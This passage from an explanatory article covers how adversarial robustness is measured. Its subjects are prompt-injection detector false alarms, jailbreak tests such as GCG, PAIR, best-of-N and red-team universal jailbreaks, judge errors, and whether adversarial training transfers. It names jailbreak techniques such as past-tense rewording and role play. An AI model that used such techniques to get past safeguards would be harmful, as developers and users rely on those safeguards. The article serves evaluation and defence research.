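A useful report gives the share of the attacker's goals achieved after 1, 10 and 100 tries, and so on up to the limit in the threat model. It should also state whether the attacker saw the result of each try, whether the system kept its memory between tries, and how many people or separate runs the test involved. Without these details, a reader can't compare one developer's figure of 1% per attempt with another's 40% per goal.

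### Measuring harm to ordinary users

A test of a defence must also measure how well the system handles ordinary use, because a system that refuses every request is safe from attack. With the Protect AI detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. PIGuard stopped more attacks with the same drop in ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage if someone adjusted it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many real messages.

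A false-alarm rate that sounds small can be unworkable when attacks are rare. Suppose the office assistant's provider handles a million requests a day from all its customers, and 100 of those requests are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests.

| | Attacks | Ordinary requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
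| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or fewer than one in 100. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the provider needs about 105 people working eight-hour days. In general, if a share *p* of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share *t* of attacks and a share *f* of ordinary requests, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

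A developer who tests the same detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary requests will get 950 real alarms and 10 false ones, and can report that 99% of alarms are real. The figure is this high because attacks make up half of the test set, 5,000 times their share of the provider's traffic. To make half of the provider's alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary request in roughly 10,500. A test on 1,000 ordinary requests is far too small to measure a rate that low.

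Adding a second detector can help. If the provider raises an alarm only when two detectors with these error rates both flag the same input, and their errors are independent, it gets about 90 real alarms a day and 100 false ones. It also misses about ten attacks instead of five. In practice the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if their developers trained them on similar data, so the improvement would be smaller.

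The consequences also depend on how the system responds to a flagged request. If it blocks every one, about 10,000 ordinary requests fail each day. A task that takes 20 requests has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends anything outside the company would disrupt users much less than refusing the request.

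An imperfect detector may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues expect detectors to block some unsophisticated attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are the most common.

The provider can't tell from the number of alarms whether the detector still works. Suppose attackers adapt and the detector now catches 30 of the 100 daily attacks instead of 95. The average number of daily alarms falls from 10,094 to 10,029. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from one day to the next by chance, so nobody would notice a drop of 65. To measure whether the detector still works, the provider has to keep sending its own attacks through the live system, including new ones written with knowledge of the detector, and count how many the detector catches.

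## Testing chat models, where the three meanings mix

A developer's claim that a chat model "resists 97% of adversarial attacks" could come from any of three experiments. A program may have searched for prompts that would make the model answer 100 harmful requests, and failed on 97 of them. The model may have refused 970 of 1,000 prompts that people wrote to beat an earlier model. Or attackers may have attacked the live product, including its filters, and succeeded in 3% of their attempts. These experiments use the worst-case, dataset and security senses of "adversarial", respectively.

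All three usually test for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon. The table groups common tests by the meaning of "adversarial" they fit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of how researchers score such tests, counts the two automatic attacks in the table, GCG and PAIR, among the most used in research.

| Test | What happens | Sense |
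|---|---|---|
| GCG | A program adds text to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens to make an agreeable reply more likely | Worst-case, but with no limit based on meaning |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request after each failure | Worst-case, or security if it sees only what an outsider would |
| List of plain harmful requests | The tester sends each request as it stands | None: this is an ordinary test |
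| Saved jailbreaks | The tester reuses prompts that beat an earlier model | Dataset |
| Bug bounty or expert attack | People attack the product with its safeguards running | Security |

Testers also pool attacks from several sources. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red teams and published research. Pooling widens coverage, but a success rate averaged over such a pool would depend heavily on how many attacks came from each source.

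OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from human attackers. If the testers had picked those requests because Sol failed on them, that choice would explain part of Astra's lead.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to measure than misread pictures

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the move from image classifiers to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The 2025 version's milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, fits the argument better, because the authors warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

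Their first complaint is that a successful attack on a chat model has no formal definition. With an image classifier, a program can check that the change is small and the label is wrong. An attack on a chat model succeeds if the reply is harmful, which is harder to check because people who aren't experts can't easily tell whether, for example, a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Early researchers searched replies for set phrases, but most now use another language model to judge them.

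A chat model can also give different replies to the same prompt, whereas a classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that most researchers make the model choose the most probable token at every step, although chat products usually pick tokens partly at random. A model that looks safe in the test may therefore still give harmful replies a significant fraction of the time in use.

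Inputs to a chat model have no natural limit. Image researchers restrict the size of a change because a large one can alter the right answer. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, "dog" is the correct label. A chat model should never give out certain instructions, whatever the user types, so an attacker may use any text. Role play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish have all worked. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with a classifier because anyone can retrain one to be wrong. Yet some limit seems necessary, because otherwise an attacker could paste in a harmful passage, ask the model to repeat it and claim a success without having learned anything.

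Automatic search is also weaker with text. With pictures, a program that follows the gradient finds more damaging inputs than a person would. Text comes in separate tokens, so a program can't change a word slightly, and "harmful" isn't an exact quantity it can maximise. It usually aims for a substitute, such as a reply that begins with "Sure". In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on chatbots in cases where they knew that some text would make the model fail, and the best attacks of the time still missed it. When they attacked models that also accept pictures, altered pictures easily produced toxic replies. This suggests that the text attacks failed because text is hard to search, rather than because the models were especially robust. Automatic attacks have improved since then, but Nasr and colleagues' program still beat fewer challenges than their contestants did as a group.

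Weak search also removes a useful check on attacks, because testers can no longer expect an attack with an unlimited budget to succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited attacks on chat models tend to fail without a lot of manual effort. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is bad.

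Rando and colleagues also describe problems with using language models as judges. Comparing a classifier's label with the correct one takes no judgement, but a language model that grades replies makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it. It may also miss the same harmful replies as the defence. If a developer filters replies with a model much like the judge, the filter removes whatever the judge would have flagged. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even though it lets through the harmful replies that both models miss.

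Finally, companies often update chat products without notice and add filters that outsiders can't inspect, whereas researchers can download an image classifier and attack the same file years later. Schwinn and colleagues describe a case from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found that attack texts developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some of those products resisted the texts soon afterwards, but outsiders still can't tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had only blocked that attack.

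### Should researchers study simpler problems?

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should stop measuring harm and robustness in the same experiment. They suggest, for example, testing only whether an attack can make a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general.

They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden phrase, then having the attacker try to extract the key. The tester knows that a working input exists, so a failed search shows a weakness in the attack, a check that testers had lost. If an attack recovers the key from 30 of 100 such models, it misses 70% of the planted failures.

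The rest of the proposal concerns reproducibility. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to favour open models, shared leaderboards and standard software. They also want companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers. Standard software matters because small technical choices affect the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model, the attack's success rate varied from 71% to 85% across reasonable settings. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides a shared toolbox with tested versions of 13 judges, and reports that fixing bugs in existing tools raised attack success rates by up to 28%.

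Schwinn and colleagues give the main argument against their own proposal, that simple tests may miss what matters in practice. A real attacker has to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model. Automatic attacks had also failed to reveal that putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past most leading models, a weakness that took human ingenuity to discover.

Rando and colleagues likewise favour well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. For research on real-world security, they accept a vague definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. They discuss four opposing views:

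- **The field has finally taken on the real problem.** Work on chat models has largely dropped the "toy games" that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Rando and colleagues answer that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving open-ended ones.
- **Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent.** A classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. The difficulty is that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
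- **Layers of safeguards may be enough.** Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems prevent rigorous testing.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** They allow that this may be true in general, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

No published reply seems to answer the paper point by point. Beyer and colleagues share many of its worries but note, as a reason for optimism, that image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticised its standard measures.

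There is also some evidence that safeguards now slow attackers down. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, and credits companies' investment in protecting the narrow set. If attackers give up when an attack takes too much effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, making it take 30 times as long is real progress. The delay makes no difference in a worst-case test, because a harmful input still exists. People who disagree about whether the field is advancing may be using "adversarial" in different senses.

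### Red teaming as a hybrid

*Red teaming*, the EU AI Act's example of adversarial testing, is an organised attempt by people or programs to make a system misbehave before real attackers do. Much like the writers in adversarial data collection, red-teamers try a prompt, see the reply and adapt. But while a dataset builder keeps the failures as test items, a red team reports whether anyone got past the system's safeguards and how long it took, as a security tester would.

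*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper about filters that guard a chat model, describes one such exercise. Participants receive eight harmful questions and look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight. A language model grades the answers against a rubric. An answer counts as a success if it gets at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. If the unguarded model's answer scores 20 points, the guarded model's answer needs at least 10 to count, although an answer that scores 9 might also be useful to an attacker.

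Participants report their own hours. The researchers' total query count includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters. This leaves out people who used their access for other purposes, but it would also leave out a very skilled attacker whom the filters rarely refused.

A red team's results vary greatly with its members' skill. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that red teaming depends on skill, often lacks consistent rigour and regularly misses failures before release. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in the two models that proved susceptible, a search guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search. A red team's report therefore needs to describe the team's skill as well as the hours it spent testing.

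### What "no failures in N hours" can show

Suppose a red team spends 300 hours on a model and finds no jailbreak. If the team finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of finding none in N hours is

$$e^{-\lambda N}$$

This falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N, or one jailbreak per 100 hours. If the rate is just under that limit, 1,000 equally skilled people who each spend ten hours attacking the released product would still find about 100 jailbreaks.

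So a clean report can show that jailbreaks are hard for this team to find with these methods on this version of the product, but not that none exist. The limit of 3/N may also be too low, because one team's attempts are rarely independent and other attackers may be more skilled.

The result of a jailbreak test can depend heavily on when the team stops. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Had the team stopped after five, it would presumably have reported finding none. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns.

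OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying the final setup. The exercise therefore shows that the version the team attacked could fail, but not whether the updates fixed the problem.

A search that finds no jailbreaks for one kind of harm may still find them for others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found a similar or greater number in the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

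### When a list of attacks becomes an ordinary test set

Testers often save the prompts that defeated one model and run them on later models. Once developers train a new model on these prompts, its refusals show mainly that it has learned to refuse them and perhaps others like them.

Suppose a red team collects 500 prompts that broke model A. The developers of model B train it on 400 of them, and B then refuses 490 of the 500, or 98%. If those 490 include all 400 training prompts, B refuses only 90% of the 100 prompts it wasn't trained on. Those 100 were also written to attack A, so an attacker who studies B may well succeed more than 10% of the time.

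Beyer and colleagues give an example of training that protects a model mainly against one kind of attack. R2D2, which was trained to resist GCG, also held up fairly well against other attacks that try to make the model start its answer with the same words. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends less on those words. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping training and test prompts separate and regularly releasing new test prompts, perhaps every quarter.

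They also criticise the lists for being too small, typically 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Many apparent differences between models are smaller than the width of that interval.

An old list of attack prompts can still show whether a known weakness has returned, but developers should report the result as accuracy on a static test set, because nobody has tried to defeat the new version.

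### How judge errors change the result

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and 20 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failed attempts.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Failed attempts | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The tester reports about 47 successes, or 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%. If a share *s* of attempts succeed, and the judge flags a share *t* of successes and a share *f* of failed attempts, then

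$$\text{reported rate} = st + (1-s)f \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{t - f}$$

The second formula recovers the true 2% only if the tester knows the judge's error rates precisely. She would estimate a success rate of 3.1% if she thought the judge wrongly flagged 2% of failed attempts, and 0.9% if she thought it wrongly flagged 4%.

False alarms add up when an attack gets many tries. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, its errors are independent, and the tester counts a goal as achieved once the judge flags any reply. A model that never gave a harmful reply would then appear to fail on 78% of goals within 50 tries. Best-of-N, an attack that slightly scrambles a request and samples many replies, can try each request up to 10,000 times.

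*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured such errors. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average did little better than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

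The near-chance result comes from a sample containing only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. It therefore doesn't show that judges are useless in general, but it does suggest that a second judge is a poor way to check what the first one flags. Even judges that agreed almost unanimously were sometimes wrong. The human labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a stricter test of real danger would probably find fewer successful attacks.

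Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A paper that switches judges could therefore report a false improvement. They recommend reporting results from several judges and, for any new attack or defence, checking a sample of about 100 replies by hand.

In the example with 1,000 attempts, the tester could read all 47 flagged replies and remove the 29 false alarms. The two successes that the judge missed are harder to find. If she read a random 100 of the 953 unflagged replies, she would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them.

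## Whether robustness in one sense carries over to another

If a model does well on Adversarial NLI, a buyer might hope that it also resists jailbreaks, since researchers call both kinds of test adversarial. To check, researchers can run the same models on both kinds of test and compare the rankings, or train a model against one kind of adversary and test it against another.

### Ranking the same models on different tests

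In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety tests mostly measure general ability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. They checked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's *capabilities score*. It captured about 71% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
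3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety test, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If four of five models each move one place between the rankings and the fifth stays put, r is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. Two ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

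| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Statements that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks altered to fool early open chat models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 templates collected from real use | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
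| GCG | Jailbreaks found with gradients | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that fooled an earlier classifier | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | The worst change found within 8/255 | −41.8% |

A positive figure means that more capable models did better on the test. For the two image tests, Ren and colleagues used 63 classifiers and measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

The table doesn't compare the adversarial tests with one another, but it limits how well they can agree. If two tests have correlations *a* and *b* with ability across the same models, their correlation with each other must lie within

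$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For Adversarial NLI and GCG, that gives a range from −79% to 32%, and the upper limits for the other two jailbreak sets are lower. For ImageNet-A and PGD, the range is −59% to −22%, so the classifiers that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A buyer therefore can't use a score on Adversarial NLI or ImageNet-A in place of running an attack.

Adversarial datasets can become ordinary ability tests as models improve. Two of the 12 tests behind the capabilities score, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, were built by adversarial filtering. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a network called ResNet-50 got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more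 accurate models, ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with accuracy on ordinary photographs. AdvGLUE also seems to have become an ordinary ability test. The unaltered versions of its tasks had a correlation of 61.7% with ability, so the alterations hardly changed how the test ranked models.

The negative figures for jailbreaks are less certain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for GCG runs from roughly −60% to 12%, and the interval for human jailbreaks also includes zero. Some of the models belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. These results are better evidence that ability didn't protect these models from jailbreaks than that it made them more vulnerable.

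The correlations also don't establish a cause. More capable models may be better at following an elaborate role-play, or their developers may have done less safety training. All 63 image classifiers were adversarially trained, and those trained to resist larger changes may have lost more ordinary accuracy. That alone could produce a negative correlation with PGD.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed tests are more likely to track ability than scores against attacks made anew for each model. This fits PGD, but all three jailbreak sets reused attacks prepared on other models. The definition of success may matter more, because even a weak model can refuse a request, while labelling a difficult statement correctly takes skill.

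The rankings are also from 2024, when Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B were among the strongest models in the sample. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking such correlations as training methods change. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safeguards, the correlation for jailbreaks could now be positive.

### Training on the worst small changes

Training experiments, unlike rankings, can show what happens when developers deliberately make a model more robust. Researchers use "adversarial training" to mean training on worst-case changes to inputs, on examples people wrote that made a model fail, or on attacks already seen.

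For worst-case changes, Mądry and colleagues define the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formulas. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the change δ that maximizes the loss on a picture. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters θ to make that worst loss small on average. If the loss were small for every allowed change to every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed.

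Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of CIFAR-10 training images, they took seven PGD steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change per pixel, then updated the network on the altered images. This takes about eight gradient calculations per update instead of one.

The training attack has to be strong for robustness to carry over to other attacks. With large budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of pictures it produced and had no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD gave protection that carried over to an attack that maximised a different loss. The CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy against that attack, close to its 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD.

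The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit-reading network dropped sharply soon after the perturbation budget passed the 0.3 used in training. Gilmer and colleagues later defeated the same network.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The drop was much smaller for handwritten digits, from 99.2% to 98.8%. Very small networks trained against a strong attack failed to learn the task at all and gave the same answer for every picture.

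### Do the gains carry over to natural changes?

A network trained this way might still be useful if it performed better with new cameras, unusual scenes or different lighting. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet models, including many designed or trained for robustness.

They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Among models without special robustness training, accuracy on ordinary test photographs predicted accuracy on newly collected ones very well. A model that does better on the new photographs may therefore just be a better classifier. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as

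$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary photographs, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, and β is the accuracy on the new ones that the trend predicts. They also measure *relative robustness*, which is how much a training method changes acc₂ compared with the same model without it.

Suppose a standard model scores 76% on ordinary photographs and 64% on new ones. After adversarial training, it scores 60% on the ordinary photographs and 50% on the new ones. If models with 60% ordinary accuracy usually score 46% on the new photographs, the adversarially trained model's effective robustness is +4 points. Its relative robustness is −14 points because its accuracy on the new photographs fell from 64% to 50%, so the standard model is better for a user who cares about those photographs.

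On four sets of new photographs and video stills, most of the robustness methods gave no effective robustness. Adversarial training did help in one kind of test, which scores a model on its worst answer across a run of nearly identical video frames. On the two sets of this kind, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But for those built on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they still gave more wrong answers than the standard version. The benefit in this test makes sense because choosing the worst of several similar frames is close to choosing the worst small change.

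Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, and its benefits were modest. The best models gained about one or two points of effective robustness on the new photographs, and one model trained on 300 million extra images gained none.

Such gains don't seem to carry over to worst-case changes either. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, and found it was not robust to adversarial attacks. CLIP had earlier seemed unusually robust to natural changes, but according to the study, this was at least partly due to overlap between its training data and the test images.

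### Training on failures that people wrote

Training on human-written failures might improve a model more generally, because writers can change anything about a question. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (a similar language model), or questions with no model to fool. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

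The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the failures-only set included those two. The second set included two of the five drawn at random, and the third included two questions about the same passage from the group with no target. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

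| Test questions | No target | Written to fool BERT, random choice | Written to fool BERT, failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Adversarial training data helped most on other adversarial questions. DROP fits this pattern because its question writers also had to defeat a model. On ordinary datasets, adversarial data usually hurt. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary data gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, and by more than ten points on six.

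One reason is that writers avoid what the target does well. Each development set has 1,130 questions. The number beginning with "when" was 148 in the set written without a target, 103 in the random selection of adversarial questions and 50 in the failures-only set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so the writers asked about them less often. A model trained on the failures then sees few questions about dates.

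Keeping only the failures lowered scores on every dataset in the table except the questions written to fool RoBERTa. Wrong official answers may have contributed, since they are more common among a model's apparent failures and the researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each set reduced the harm. On both SQuAD and TriviaQA, RoBERTa trained on the random selection then scored within 1.3 points of the version trained without adversarial questions.

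### Why many rounds gave a different result

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round of collection. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), using a two-label version of the Adversarial NLI task. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without trying to fool a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

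To test the models, the researchers and five outside experts then wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same passages, without a model to beat. The version trained on statements written without a target led for the first four rounds, then improved little. After 20 rounds, the version trained against the updated target got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the other version, which therefore got about 79% right. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect, but the slowdown in the other version's improvement suggests that buying more ordinary statements wouldn't have closed the gap.

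Updating the target seems to have prevented the narrowing that Kaushik and colleagues saw. As the model learned to handle one kind of statement, writers had to find another. Their statements became more varied and complex, with fewer accidental clues to the answer. A model given only the statement, without the passage, predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for statements written without a target. The data also helped a newer kind of model, ALBERT, though by less. It scored 85.8% after training on these statements and 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones.

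The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at the start of their 20 rounds. The later gain from adversarial data was on new statements about passages already used in training, with around 700 training examples per passage. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested on entirely different datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tested on outside datasets, the models trained on each of the three collections did about equally well, and no better than the model before this training.

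Together, the results support using many rounds of adversarial collection when a developer can cover the material the model will be used on, but they don't show that this makes a model more robust in general. Wallace and colleagues thought that a much larger project might do so, but their study used ten passages, which is too few to tell.

### Training on attacks already seen

Developers often train chat models to resist known attacks. Results from 2025 for two such models, MetaSecAlign and R2D2, suggest that this training gives little protection against new attacks.

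The general question is hard to study in chat models, because judges make mistakes and people disagree about what counts as harm. The board game Go avoids both problems, since the rules decide who wins. Programs also play Go far better than people, so their failures are hard to attribute to a lack of skill.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). An earlier team had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which it failed to defend. People easily learn to counter this *cyclic attack*, and the attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

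KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, so a developer who stopped testing there would have reported an attack success rate of 0%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the defended program, letting them query its network on any position but not see its parameters. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's image-style network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the defender spends looking ahead before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 steps.

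| Defender | Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | New attacker with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 42% |
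| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defender from the nine-round contest lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had trained on. But the separately trained attacker, which had never faced the earlier defenders, beat it 81% of the time at 512 steps. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. Nearly all the successful attackers still used a ring-shaped group, with variations that would seem minor to a person, so the defender had learned to counter particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

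The defences made attacks harder. The last two results for the separately trained attacker show that giving the defender more search could almost stop it. But the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games against the same defender with far more search. A tester who had tried only the separately trained attacker would therefore have overstated the program's robustness.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They also expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside Go, because attackers in other settings aren't restricted to a limited set of legal moves. In one respect, though, their test was harsher than real use, because the attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of the defender. The operator of a live system may notice repeated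 attempts and update it.

### Which kinds of robustness carry over

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies compared here ran the test.

| From | To | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Adversarial NLI and ImageNet-A | Supported | Ren and colleagues |
| General ability | Resisting saved jailbreaks | Not supported for 2024 models | Ren and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | Resisting small worst-case changes | Contradicted among adversarially trained classifiers | Calculated from Ren and colleagues |
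| Training on PGD | Resisting other gradient attacks within the same budget | Supported | Mądry and colleagues |
| Training on small changes | New photographs | Mostly contradicted | Taori and colleagues |
| Training on small changes | The worst of several similar video frames | Partly supported, but overall accuracy fell | Taori and colleagues |
| Training on one model's failures | Questions written to fool other models | Supported | Kaushik and colleagues |
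| Training on one round of failures | Ordinary questions from other sources | Mostly contradicted | Kaushik and colleagues |
| Training on many rounds of adversarial writing | New statements about the same passages | Supported | Wallace and colleagues |
| Training on many rounds of adversarial writing | Other datasets | No gain found | Wallace and colleagues |
| Training on a known attack | The same attack | Supported | Tseng and colleagues |
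| Training on a known attack | Newly trained attackers | Contradicted, though some attacks became harder | Tseng and colleagues |
| Training on human-written failures | Small worst-case changes | Untested | None |
| Training on small changes to pictures | Attackers of a whole deployed system | Untested | None |
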